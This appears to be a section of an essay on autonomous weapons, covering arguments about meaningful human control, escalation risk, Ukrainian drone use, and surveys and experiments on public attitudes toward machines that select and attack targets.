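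### Schwarz's doubts about control

Schwarz argues that people may lack this opportunity even when they formally have the final say. She writes about weapons that use artificial intelligence to find or recommend targets, while a person approves or supervises the attack. Like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, she starts from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility. On her reading, to be responsible, an operator must decide freely, know enough to foresee what may happen, and see herself as a moral agent. Schwarz thinks AI weapons undermine these conditions in several ways.

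Schwarz, following Sharkey, links automation bias to the quick, automatic reasoning that people often use with computers, in which they fit fragments into a familiar story, play down doubt and ignore missing evidence. People also tend to attribute intentions to complicated machines and then treat them as experts.

Operators also have trouble finding out why the software chose a target. Suppose a commander orders an attack that seems to single out people with dark skin. An operator who knows the commander's prejudices may have grounds to challenge the order. But if software has picked up a similar bias from its training data, the operator has no comparable knowledge of the software's background. Experience with the system is of limited help, because frequent updates can make what the operator has learned out of date.

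Speed makes all this worse. Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships, completes its task within seconds. Schwarz adds that even when people have more time, software can rush them, because a list of predicted threats and recommended attacks creates a sense of urgency.

Schwarz does not think designers can simply fix these problems. Armies want AI because it is fast and can process more data than people can, but these qualities also make it hard for people to follow. She fears that soldiers who mostly choose among a computer's recommendations will gradually lose the ability to judge whether to kill at all.

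Her argument is convincing for fast, opaque systems with many targets, but less so for simpler weapons. A commander might spend a morning studying an evacuated trench system, then release a munition that has a fixed, well-understood target profile and is active for ten minutes. This commander has time to deliberate and knows roughly what will trigger an attack. Schwarz could reply that armies will not be satisfied with such simple weapons. That prediction may be right, but a treaty could limit what armies choose. The loss of moral skill is also a prediction, and she offers no measurements of soldiers' judgement before and after they used the systems she criticises.

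Schwarz still thinks that meaningful human control is useful as a legal concept, because it can secure a minimum of human involvement.

Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, are more optimistic. They want people to make all the moral decisions and machines to only carry them out. Where possible, people would decide in advance, when they have time to think. Because an early decision rests on less knowledge of the situation, they also want someone to be able to adjust the plan at the last minute. This seems a good answer to Schwarz if events move slowly enough for a person to follow and the radio link works.

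### Making war easier to start

A government that goes to war usually has to expect some of its soldiers to die. If machines take their place, the government has less to lose by going to war and may need less public support for it. This is a kind of moral hazard, in which people take more risks because others will suffer the consequences. Small Wars Journal's *RPA Ethics* lists it among the ethical concerns about remotely piloted aircraft.

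NATO's 1999 war over Kosovo shows how one-sided the risk can be. Olsthoorn reports that about 500 civilians died and that NATO had no deaths, but this does not establish that NATO would have stayed out of the war if it had expected casualties. American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen are better evidence that lower risk can lead governments to use force they would otherwise avoid. Olsthoorn accepts the critics' point that governments can use drones where crewed aircraft are out of the question. A drone may kill fewer civilians than a crewed aircraft would in the same attack, but any civilians it kills are additional deaths if there would otherwise have been no attack.

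But people piloted those drones, so a requirement of human control would have allowed the strikes. Governments are tempted to use force mainly when their own side stays safe, which remote control already achieves. Autonomy adds to the temptation by reducing the number of pilots a government needs. Human control can therefore restrain a government by making attacks take more labour. A rule that every drone must have its own pilot would restrain it more than a rule that let one officer approve a long list of targets.

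Casualties do not deter every government. Russia has continued its war in Ukraine despite very heavy losses. When casualties do deter governments, the result isn't always good. In a later preface to his book, Walzer writes that there surely should have been an intervention to stop the massacres in Rwanda in 1994. Countries might have been more willing to intervene if they could have done so without risking their soldiers. Walzer also thinks that limited force, such as the no-fly zones over Iraq in the 1990s, is much easier to justify than full-scale war. Weapons that keep soldiers safer might sometimes lead governments to use limited force instead of fighting a large war.

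They might also provoke later attacks. A Pakistani Taliban commander claimed that each drone attack brought him three or four suicide bombers, mostly from the victims' families. He had an obvious motive to exaggerate, but a government that considers only its own immediate casualties may underestimate the harm that will follow from an attack.

### Crises that move too fast

Suppose two navies patrol a strait with autonomous boats. One boat misclassifies a flare as an attack and fires. The other navy's boats return fire within seconds, and the remaining boats on both sides then open fire too. They could sink dozens of vessels before either government learned of the first shot.

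Schwarz recounts a comparable cascade in 2010, when high-frequency trading algorithms wiped 600 points off the Dow Jones index within minutes. Investors recovered most of the loss the same day, but nobody can reverse the sinking of a warship. Testing may not reveal the danger. Sharkey told the Lords committee that simulations cannot show how an autonomous weapon will behave in battle, particularly against other military systems.

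Defensive weapons could set off an exchange of fire too. Sharkey described MANTIS, a German system that shoots down mortar shells and can work out where they came from. An army might connect it to a weapon that automatically fires back at that place, and nobody would check first whether the mortar had been in the middle of a village.

A person can sometimes break such a chain. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. He had a few minutes to think and a good reason for doubt, since a real first strike would hardly have consisted of only five missiles. But human judgment can also fail under pressure, as it did when the crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner. Human control helps in a crisis if someone has enough time to question the information and the authority to wait.

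Uncrewed weapons can also make waiting easier. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump said that having someone aboard would have made a big difference, and he called off a retaliatory strike. The danger comes more from letting weapons retaliate without human approval than from the absence of a crew. A navy could limit this danger by letting its uncrewed boats shoot down incoming missiles by themselves but requiring a human decision before they attack another vessel.

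### Force without many hands

A ruler who wants to massacre opponents normally needs many people to help. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the path to a lethal attack into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war through to the attack itself. People who carry out these stages have chances to refuse. When Lussu decided not to shoot the Austrian officer, he asked his corporal whether he would, and the corporal refused too. With enough autonomous weapons, a ruler might need only a small group of loyal officers and technicians.

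This safeguard has never been very reliable, since rulers have often found enough soldiers willing to commit atrocities. Graves found a willing sergeant at once. Autonomous weapons still need people to arm, transport and repair them, though these people may not know what the next mission is. The argument depends only on there being enough refusals to slow a ruler down or make the plan too risky, not on every soldier having a conscience.

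Meaningful human control does little to preserve this safeguard, because it concerns the quality of people's decisions and doesn't require many people to agree. If an attack takes one minute to approve, ten loyal officers can approve 600 in an hour. They could carry out a coup even if each of them fully understood every attack. To prevent that, a country would have to divide authority over the weapons among people who do not all depend on the same leader, and protect those who refuse to use them.

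### What commanders want from control

Commanders want weapons to do what they intend. Sharkey told the Lords committee about REDOWL, a device that could locate a sniper by sound, turn and shoot. It would also fire at ricochets, and possibly at friendly soldiers who were shooting at the sniper. He said the ricochet problem had kept it from being deployed. The risk to friendly soldiers is enough reason to reject such a weapon, without any theory of dignity.

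Weapons that keep learning are a particular problem. Paddy Walker, a former cavalry officer who gave evidence alongside Sharkey, imagined a commander releasing some of these weapons. By the next day they would have learned different things, and one might have missed a software update because it was behind a hill. The commander would no longer know what each could be relied on to do.

Simpler systems can also go wrong. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. The United States also has a diplomatic interest in control. Small Wars Journal suggests that more autonomy may bring speed and effectiveness, but that closer human control makes it easier to operate with allies.

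This gives commanders reason to want predictable weapons, but not necessarily to approve every shot. A commander may be satisfied with a torpedo that reliably hits the ship someone chose before launch. Van Diggelen and colleagues give three reasons an army might go further and let a weapon act without constant direction. The enemy may jam the radio link, an attack may come too fast for an operator, or there may be more drones than people to fly them.

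### Strawser's duty to avoid needless risk

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that armies may have a duty to use uncrewed aircraft. Olsthoorn quotes the principle behind his argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Someone who orders another person to pursue a good goal should not expose that person to a potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot.
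2. The safer means must not be unjust or make the world worse, and other things must be equal.
3. Uncrewed aircraft protect their crews without interfering with their ability to act justly.
4. So an army engaged in a justified action should use them, where they can do the job.

1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes Strawser's view that drones continue a long history of moving warriors farther from their enemies. An essay from the ELCA, an American Lutheran church, objects that wearing armour against an enemy who can shoot back is morally different from making it impossible for him to reach you. This difference may explain why riskless killing seems unfair, but an officer would find it hard to justify a soldier's death to his parents on the grounds that it gave the enemy a chance.

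Because of the condition about justice, Strawser's principle does not always require the attack that is safest for the soldiers. Van Diggelen and colleagues retell a case from Afghanistan in which Taliban fighters were firing from the roof of a small apartment building that might have had families inside. The Americans could destroy the building, approach it and aim at the fighters, or withdraw. Shelling was the safest way for them to attack, but the principle would not require it if it killed the families unjustly.

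Walzer thinks that soldiers must sometimes accept more risk to protect civilians. He gives the example of Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who shouted into cellars before throwing bombs into them, even though any Germans inside might have come out shooting. At one cellar, Richards and another man shouted twice, heard nothing and were about to pull the pins when a young woman, whose family was also in the cellar, came up the steps.

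A robot could have shouted a third time and waited without putting a soldier at risk. Olsthoorn makes a similar point about drones, which can fly lower and slower than crewed aircraft and give their operators a better view. If using drones protects both soldiers and civilians, it would be strange to send soldiers just to prove their courage.

Strawser's principle favours autonomy only where close human control would endanger soldiers, so it does not create a general duty to use autonomous weapons. A remote crew can still make the decisions, and a pilot on another continent is no safer if the drone chooses its own targets. Close control might endanger soldiers if, perhaps, operators have to stay near the front to keep a signal, or jamming stops the drones and infantry must attack instead. Even then, the autonomous weapon would have to fight as justly as the alternatives. Simpson and Müller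 (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, argue that the crucial question is whether such weapons redistribute risk fairly, and that some would. An army that protected its soldiers by shifting risk to civilians would fail this test.

### Jamming in Ukraine

These conditions are common in Ukraine. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) quotes a pilot, Mex, who said that his unit could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without AI guidance. According to Trench Art, such guidance can steer a drone to its target after the operator has lost contact. Ukrainian units began using it on a large scale in short-range quadcopters in 2025, and in longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

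A weapon that loses contact with its operator does not necessarily choose its own target. With one Ukrainian interceptor drone, the pilot confirms the target by eye and presses a button, and the drone then flies at the target. The pilot can still adjust the drone's thrust or detonate it. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press, in *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, that such "task-level autonomy" includes tracking and final guidance but falls short of full independence. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* likewise found that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine wants an AI-driven army* reports that humans still pull the trigger in systems the country's military AI centre is developing.

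The division is less clear for long-range strikes. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) relays a ministry's account in which operators fly the drones to a designated target grid, where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting. If an operator has already chosen a particular fuel tank, the software only has to find it, but if the operator has chosen only the grid, the software may be selecting the target, as it did in Zaporizhzhia. Someone could say in both cases that a human pulled the trigger.

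Pilots have practical doubts about handing even the final approach to AI. Bohdan, who flies drones for Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was still unfinished and worked poorly on vehicles moving over uneven ground. He expected wider use of drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which the enemy cannot jam. The Institute for the Study of War reported in June 2025 that both sides had turned to these drones after difficulties with machine learning. The cable lets the pilot see the target and change course until the end, so an army can overcome jamming this way without giving up close control. The cable does not help when there are too few pilots or too little time.

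## What surveys, experiments and deliberation show about people's values

The values discussed so far come mostly from philosophers, lawyers, officers and campaigners. Other people may not share them or may rank them differently. Since 2013 researchers have tried to find out what other people value through polls, experiments, design exercises and group discussions. Their results concern values in the descriptive sense, meaning what people consider important.

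### Turning values into design requirements

Value sensitive design is a method for building such findings into technology. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn began developing it for computer systems in the early 1990s, because they wanted designers to discuss moral questions early on. Designers who use it go back and forth between three kinds of work:

- Conceptual work: they decide whom the technology will affect, which values are at stake and how to handle conflicts between them. The people affected include many who will never use the technology.
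- Empirical work: they ask or observe these people to learn what they value and what they would give up for it.
- Technical work: they study how a design helps or hinders those values, and change it.

Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2019), in *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, recommend writing out the steps from a value to a norm, and from the norm to a design requirement, so that people can see and dispute each one. For the munition that mistakes a covered trailer for an armoured vehicle, the value is civilian lives. The norm might be that the munition must not search roads that families are using, and the requirement might be software that rejects any search area containing such a road. An officer could accept the value and the norm but object that the map of such roads will be out of date within a day.

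Even a simple requirement can serve one group and harm another. Many rifles have a safety catch that the soldier has to move before firing. Some pistols have the safety built into the trigger instead, which still prevents accidental shots but lets the user fire sooner. This suits the user but may harm the person in front of the gun, who might have lived if the shooter had needed another second.

Value sensitive design is hard to apply to weapons. Armies keep much of the design work secret, and designers are unlikely to interview the people with the most at stake, those the weapon may kill. Published work using the method also tends to stop before the technical part. The existing work on autonomous weapons is mostly empirical, and most participants were in no danger from the weapons.

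### What the polls ask

Ipsos, a market research company, ran the largest polls, surveying adults online for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch co-founded. Human Rights Watch (2021) gives the wording of the question. Respondents read that the United Nations was reviewing the strategic, legal and moral implications of lethal autonomous weapons, and that such weapons would select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike current drones, where humans do both. Ipsos then asked how they felt about the use of these weapons in war.

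| When Ipsos asked | Countries | Opposed | Not opposed | Unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2017 | 23 | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| November–December 2018 | 26 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| November 2020–January 2021 | 28 | 61% | 21% | 17% |

The percentages for 2017 and 2018 come from Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose…* (2019). The Turkish news site Bianet puts the 2018 sample at 18,795 people. The last row is from Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), which covered 20,505 people. For the same poll, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) gives 62% opposed, a negligible difference from Ipsos' figure. Some of the rise after 2017 may be due to the countries Ipsos added.

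The averages hide large differences between countries. In 2018, 50% of respondents in India and 41% in Israel supported the weapons, while 78% in Turkey opposed them. These three figures need particular care because Ipsos warns, in the notes to a later poll on the same subject (*New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems*, 2024), that its samples in India, Israel, Turkey and six other countries are more urban, better educated or richer than the population. The average in that poll also isn't weighted by population, so India counts the same as Norway.

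The question gives respondents no reason to want the weapons. It mentions a moral review and contrasts the weapons with human control, but leaves out how often people and machines make mistakes, what the enemy has, and what an army would do without the weapons. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) adds that people who dislike all weapons will also say they are opposed. An earlier international poll has the same problem and a weaker sample. *Global majority want autonomous weapons banned* (Robohub, 2015) explains that volunteers translated the poll into 14 languages and just over 1,000 people from 54 countries answered, but they were not representative of those countries.

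Ipsos also asked opponents for their reasons. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *61% opposed to the development of Killer Robots* (2019), 66% of them were concerned that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", and 54% that they would be "unaccountable". Since only 61% of respondents were opposed, these figures represent about 40% and 33% of everyone polled. The phrase about a moral line closely resembles the campaign's own slogan. Respondents who agreed with it may have meant it, but they may not have come up with it themselves, and they could have had very different things in mind. For example, someone who expects machines to hit schools could describe that as crossing a moral line.

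### Six uses of military AI

A better way to find out whether human control matters to people is to vary the amount of control and see whether their answers change. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) did this with an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, conducted in January 2026. Respondents judged six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. In each group, the software gave advice in one use, acted with a person in the loop in another, and acted alone in the third.

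Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation increased. Lethal force by a fully autonomous system had the least support in all nine countries. This is the strongest recent evidence that many people want human control over killing in particular, and don't simply dislike armies using AI. But a use can rank last of six without most people rejecting it outright, and Jungherr and colleagues call public opinion "conditionally permissive". The survey ended a month before the missile strike on the school in Minab, which may have changed some people's minds.

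The researchers separately asked whether respondents thought it morally unacceptable for machines to make life-and-death decisions. Those who did were less willing to accept fully autonomous killing, but holding this view did little to predict support for the whole set of uses. The best predictor of that support was whether someone thought AI was good for society, followed by how readily they favoured military force.

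Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. Perhaps they thought their own side should have the technology if it was dangerous. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were also more supportive. These correlations don't establish that one attitude caused another, but they suggest that some respondents were thinking about who would use the weapons and against whom, which the question about control leaves open.

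### Does necessity change people's minds?

In 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter carried out an early American survey in which about 55% of adults opposed autonomous weapons. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reported that service members, veterans and people with relatives in the military were more strongly opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops most of all, although some critics of a ban had said that these decisions should be left to the military. The result doesn't show why these groups were more opposed. They may have been thinking of conscience, unreliable equipment or their careers.

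Michael Horowitz repeated a version of her question with added scenarios in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016). According to Rosendorf and colleagues' summary, opposition weakened substantially when the autonomous weapons were more militarily useful than the alternatives. Horowitz later told an audience that moral qualms "go away" when people hear that adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology, according to *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a report in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News.

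Carpenter criticised this approach in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Carpenter, 2016). In his reply, *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Horowitz, 2016), Horowitz called her survey path-breaking and the starting point for his own. They agree that Americans dislike the idea of autonomous weapons when they hear it without context. It is still unclear how much it matters that context can change Americans' answers.

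A plain question, without added conditions, has some merit because a researcher who adds enough conditions can get people to approve of almost anything. Many opponents of torture would accept it in a story where it is certain to save a city, but would still want the law to forbid it because they don't expect real cases to be like the story. Someone could similarly approve of an autonomous weapon that is necessary and effective, but still support a ban because they doubt governments' claims that their weapons meet those conditions.

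But respondents to a plain question also imagine a context, perhaps from films. And a government that wants these weapons will tell its citizens that the enemy has them and that soldiers will die without them. Horowitz's scenarios are a reasonable guide to how the public may respond then.

### A training camp near a village

Rosendorf and colleagues tested something closer to the concern for civilian lives. They asked 999 American adults, between 7 and 9 June 2022, to read about a United Nations mission against Boko Haram in Nigeria. In the scenario, a commander can attack a suspected insurgent camp in a village with either a drone whose pilot chooses the target or one whose computer program chooses it. Either drone might hit civilians by mistake.

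The researchers then randomly varied what participants read about the risk. Some read nothing more. Others read that, in previous operations, the two drones had been equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, or that the piloted drone had been slightly or much more likely to do so. Participants had to say which drone the commander should use.

Only 7% of participants who read nothing about the risk chose the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it doubled when participants read that the risks were equal, and rose another tenfold when they read that the piloted drone was slightly more dangerous to civilians. That would raise the share from 7% to about 13% and then to about 60%. Describing the piloted drone as much more dangerous had no significant further effect, so roughly a third of participants seem to have wanted a human pilot even when that put civilians in much more danger.

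This is almost the question of whether someone would still want human control if a machine spared more civilians. Most participants apparently would not. Yet most chose the pilot when the risks were equal, so they may have thought human control was worth having if it added no risk. The third who never switched may value control in itself, or may not have believed the figures.

People may also prefer a pilot at equal stated risk partly because they don't believe the risks are equal. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, people who read the scenario without any figures guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55% of the time and the piloted one about 37%. Those who guessed a lower error rate for the autonomous drone were more likely to choose it. But people who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the pilot, so fear of mistakes cannot fully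 explain the preference.

Responsibility made little difference to which drone people chose. Another group read that the risks were equal and that officers would be held accountable if the strike unlawfully killed civilians. They were no more likely to choose the autonomous drone than those who read only that the risks were equal. In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone they preferred. One sentence may not have been enough to convince people that officers would be held accountable. Still, few participants mentioned responsibility when explaining their choice in their own words, although it is one of the main arguments among philosophers.

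The results on dignity are harder to interpret. A month after the experiment, 836 of the participants answered three more questions, which the researchers combined into a measure of concern for human dignity:

- whether even terrorists should be treated with dignity;
- whether "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans";
- whether an automated method of execution would be a worse violation of prisoners' dignity.

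People with higher scores were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. But agreeing that only humans should kill humans is very close to preferring a human pilot, so some correlation was to be expected whatever people think about dignity. The correlation also weakened when the piloted drone put more civilians at risk.

Of the 1,037 people in the further survey, 71% saw no difference between the drones in respect for dignity, but 41% thought it less ethical for the computer program to kill. Some people evidently object morally for reasons they would not describe as a matter of dignity. One participant in the main experiment wrote that if a drone kills people, "it needs to be done by human hands". Another preferred the pilot because people have compassion and computers do not, which is closer to the argument about mercy.

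All the participants were American, and they tended to be better educated than Americans overall. They had to choose one of the two drones, so they could not tell the commander to call off the attack. The most artificial part of the survey was that it gave them a reliable comparison of risks. No army has published such a comparison, and people who hear rival claims about error rates may not switch as readily as those who read a single figure in a survey.

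### The convoy near Mosul

Verdiesen and colleagues wanted to know which values people associate with autonomous weapons. They selected nine values from the literature, a short survey and expert interviews, then wrote a story about a drone protecting a military convoy near Mosul in Iraq. The drone detects a vehicle approaching at high speed from behind a mountain range, identifies the driver as a known insurgent, and detects large weapon-shaped objects with the four people inside. It attacks and kills all four, along with five children playing near the road.

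The story had three versions. In one, a human operated the drone, and in another the drone was autonomous. In the third, the autonomous drone "independently deliberates between a series of options" and weighs their pros and cons before deciding to attack. Participants then rated statements such as "The actions of the drone respect human dignity" from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree).

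There were two groups of participants. The first consisted of 239 people at the Dutch Ministry of Defence, 149 of them military and 227 of them men. About 40 military contacts had passed the survey on by e-mail. The second consisted of 294 civilians whom the researchers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. These are the average ratings for four of the nine statements, with a range where the two autonomous versions differed:

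| Statement | Defence staff: human-operated | Defence staff: autonomous | Civilians: human-operated | Civilians: autonomous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The drone's actions respect human dignity | 36 | 24–28 | 29 | 31 |
| The drone's actions worry me | 53 | 67–72 | 58 | 66–70 |
| I trust the drone to act correctly in future | 41 | 30 | 43 | 40–42 |
| The drone is to blame | 23 | 15–18 | 29 | 49–50 |

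Verdiesen and colleagues conclude that defence staff and civilians share common ground on dignity and anxiety. The results support this for anxiety, since both groups found the autonomous drones more worrying, but not for dignity. Defence staff rated the human-operated drone 36 for dignity, the ordinary autonomous drone 28 and the deliberating one 24. Civilians rated them 29, 31 and 31, which is practically no difference and slightly favours the autonomous drones. The researchers describe the civilian ratings as equal when they report them, but later say only that the effect was "less apparent" among civilians.

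Both groups gave low ratings for dignity throughout, but this agreement may be due to the five children who die in every version. Participants may have thought that killing them was incompatible with dignity whoever or whatever chose the target. A version without the children would have been a much better test of whether a lawful attack by a machine wrongs the people in the vehicle.

That leaves anxiety as the common ground, and Verdiesen and colleagues admit that anxiety is an emotion, not a moral value. It may still be a response to something people value. Defence staff rated the autonomous drones 11 points lower on trust, which might explain their anxiety. It does not explain the anxiety of civilians, who trusted all three drones about equally but were still more worried by the autonomous ones.

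The blame ratings don't measure responsibility in the sense that matters for control, because participants rated only whether the drone was to blame and had no chance to blame a pilot, a commander or a programmer. Civilians were much more willing to blame the drone when it was autonomous. If the public responded like this to a real attack, they might blame the drone instead of the people who sent it. Defence staff were reluctant to blame any of the drones, perhaps because they are used to asking who gave the order.

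The results don't show that soldiers care more about dignity than civilians do, because the groups differed in too many other ways, including sex, nationality and how they were recruited. They may also have imagined different scenes. Someone who has served in Iraq would recognise a car speeding towards a convoy as a threat, whereas a civilian may never have considered that. The researchers call their work exploratory and say the two groups cannot be compared directly.

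### Twelve experts discuss a rock

Quick ratings of an unfamiliar story may not reflect people's considered views. In 2022 two of the same researchers published the results of a value deliberation, in which participants rank options, discuss the values behind them and then rank the options again. They invited 33 experts from the armed forces, government, industry, research and non-governmental organisations. Fourteen joined one of two online sessions, and twelve gave usable answers.

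In their scenario, an autonomous weapon protects soldiers who are clearing a road of explosives. It detects movement behind a large rock 300 metres away. This is how the experts ranked what it might do next, from most to least acceptable:

| Before the discussion | After the discussion |
| --- | --- |
| Detect weapons aimed at the soldiers, and only warn them | The same |
| Detect the weapons, and ask permission to attack | The same |
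| Also identify three enemy fighters by their faces with 99% confidence, and ask permission | The same |
| Detect the weapons, and attack automatically | Identify the fighters by their faces, and attack automatically |
| Identify the fighters by their faces, and attack automatically | Detect the weapons, and attack automatically |
| None of these is acceptable | The same |

Both times, the experts ranked every option in which the weapon attacked by itself below every option in which a person made the decision. This fits the surveys, though twelve people who work on autonomous weapons are not a representative sample of any other group. They also ranked "none of these" last, but other experts might have ranked it differently.

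The discussion changed very little. Two neighbouring options swapped places, and most participants said they had not changed their ranking or had not meant to. The researchers see this as a sign that discussing values can change people's views, perhaps unconsciously. But no group ranked the options twice without a discussion in between, and people often give slightly different answers when asked the same thing again.

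The experts' comments are more informative than their rankings of the options. Some military participants thought that 99% confidence made the weapon more reliable, while a computer vision specialist thought that 99% was too uncertain and made the weapon harder to understand. Another participant objected to the facial recognition because of privacy. The discussion showed that participants disagreed about what the number meant, whereas a survey would have recorded only that they disagreed about the option. More facts might resolve that disagreement, though the privacy objection would remain.

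The experts also picked relevant values from a list of 16. Safety, meaningful human control, proportionality, accountability, responsibility, predictability, reliability and explainability came out as relevant. Human dignity was also on the list but did not come out as relevant, although some participants named the dehumanisation of the target as a disadvantage. When asked what was missing, the experts added distinction, necessity and precaution, which are central to the law of armed conflict.

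### Designing a weapon on a budget

A participatory value evaluation asks people to choose what to pay for, so they can't simply call every value important. Researchers used this method in Australia between 13 March and 22 May 2023, with 1,980 people who roughly matched the population in age, sex and education. The Australian government funded the work. Engineers, lawyers, ethicists and non-governmental organisations helped choose the two weapons in the study and their features.

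Before designing anything, 54% of participants said they supported autonomous systems that can select and attack targets, and 33% said they did not. Opposition was much higher in the Ipsos polls, where 61% opposed lethal autonomous weapons, but the samples, dates and wording all differ, and the Australian question did not use the word "lethal".

The first task was to improve an autonomous submarine that clears mines. In its basic form, the submarine could detonate a mine by itself if it was 99% sure that it had found one. Participants had a limited budget for more human control, better sensors, more Australian parts and extra batteries. The results for human control were:

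- 31% added none.
- 61% required the submarine to ask permission when it was less than 99% certain.
- 6% required it always to ask permission.
- 1% also required people to monitor it every hour.

The most popular choice let the submarine act alone whenever it was confident, and 92% of participants overall were content with that. Most people spread their money over all four features, but about 8% made human control their clear priority. One participant thought a wrong decision deep underwater was "not that big of an issue" because it was unlikely to hurt anyone.

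The second weapon was an autonomous drone that drops bombs. Participants read that it had accurately struck the intended target in 98% of cases. They could buy some of seven features, and these were the shares for six of them:

| Feature | Share of participants who chose it |
| --- | --- |
| Video recording of bombings | 40% |
| Emergency communication system | 39% |
| Extra battery power | 32% |
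| Human-assisted decision making | 28% |
| Clasp for spreading seeds | 18% |
| Swarm mode | 10% |

The seventh was a geographical restriction on where the drone could operate. Participants could afford at most about a quarter of the features on offer, so these figures don't show that 72% of Australians don't mind if a drone decides whom to bomb. If all seven features had cost the same and people had chosen at random, about 25% would have picked each one. Human-assisted decision making was chosen slightly more often than that. Its price also matters, since a participant who wanted it but found that it used up most of the budget might reasonably have bought two cheaper features instead. To find out how much people valued human control, the researchers would have to offer it at several prices and see when people stopped buying it.

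Human control was also up against an unusual alternative, an emergency communication system that could help in a bushfire. Some participants chose that system because they had lost their phone signal during one. Choosing it over human control suggests that a person thinks a dual-purpose drone would be useful to Australia, but it is little evidence of whether they think a human should approve a bombing. If the alternatives had been a larger bomb and a faster engine, human control might have been much more popular.

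The stated accuracy of 98% probably had a large effect. Participants who chose human control mostly wrote that they wanted to prevent mistakes, and they had just read that the drone rarely made any. One wanted to make sure that the supposed attackers weren't on "a party boat or something". Everyone saw the same accuracy figure, so we can't tell from this exercise how many would have chosen human control at 90% or 60%. The American experiment suggests that the number could change a great deal. Real systems, including Project Maven, have sometimes been far less accurate. Participants also weren't told how often a human would have hit the wrong target, or whether the intended target was always lawful.

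People who had opposed autonomous systems in the opening question later chose many different combinations of features, with varying amounts of human control. The researchers take this as evidence that the public's views are more nuanced than a yes-or-no question suggests. That is probably true, but opponents had no way to reject the drone. Someone who thinks it should not exist might still buy the video camera so that there is at least evidence of what it does.

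Without the participants' written explanations, the researchers would have credited them with values they did not have in mind. The researchers had included video recording to represent accountability, but participants more often wanted it to check what had happened, settle disputes or improve the drone. Participants also usually treated human control as a way to avoid errors, whereas the researchers had offered it as something valuable in itself.

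The comparison between the two weapons, a submarine and a drone, supports the finding that people care more about human control when lives are at stake. Of those who gave the submarine no human control, 23% chose human-assisted decisions for the drone, and several participants said a person had to be involved because the drone would carry bombs over places where people live. However, the submarine task used sliders and the drone task used yes-or-no choices, and the two tasks weighed human control against different features, so these differences may explain some of the change.

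### From what people value to what is right

In 2018, half the survey respondents in India supported autonomous weapons, and more than three quarters of those in Turkey opposed them. This difference in opinion doesn't seem to make the same attack permissible for an Indian army and wrong for a Turkish one. People in either country could be mistaken, and we can't determine which from the number who hold each view.

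Critics of value sensitive design see this problem in the method as a whole. They argue that unless designers start with some ethical commitments, they cannot distinguish moral values from mere preferences, and may build in what most people want at the expense of a minority. Many Australians spent money on locally made parts for the submarine. That preference is sensible, but it would be a poor excuse if the submarine killed a diver whom a human operator would have noticed.

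Surveys can still be relevant to what is right, because many moral views depend on beliefs about facts. The Americans who guessed that an autonomous drone would choose the wrong target 55% of the time had a good reason to prefer a pilot, if their guess was right. If tests showed that it was wrong, they would have reason to reconsider by their own standards. Their opposition is good evidence that they care about accuracy, though only weak evidence of how accurate such drones are.

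Some arguments depend partly on what people think. Sparrow argues that sending a robot to kill someone is disrespectful partly because people regard it that way. But 71% of Americans in one survey saw no difference in dignity between the two drones, and civilians in the convoy study rated them about the same, which counts against his argument. He could point to the 41% who thought killing by a computer program was less ethical, but agreement on this is less widespread than agreement about mutilating corpses. Similarly, if people who live beneath autonomous drones are terrified of them, that is a harm, whether or not their fear is well founded. The existing surveys don't measure this fear, because their participants were imagining someone else's war.

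Public opinion may also have some authority even when it is mistaken, since armies act on behalf of citizens and the law of war refers to the "public conscience". That would give a government a reason to respect people's views, but not a reason to think they are true.

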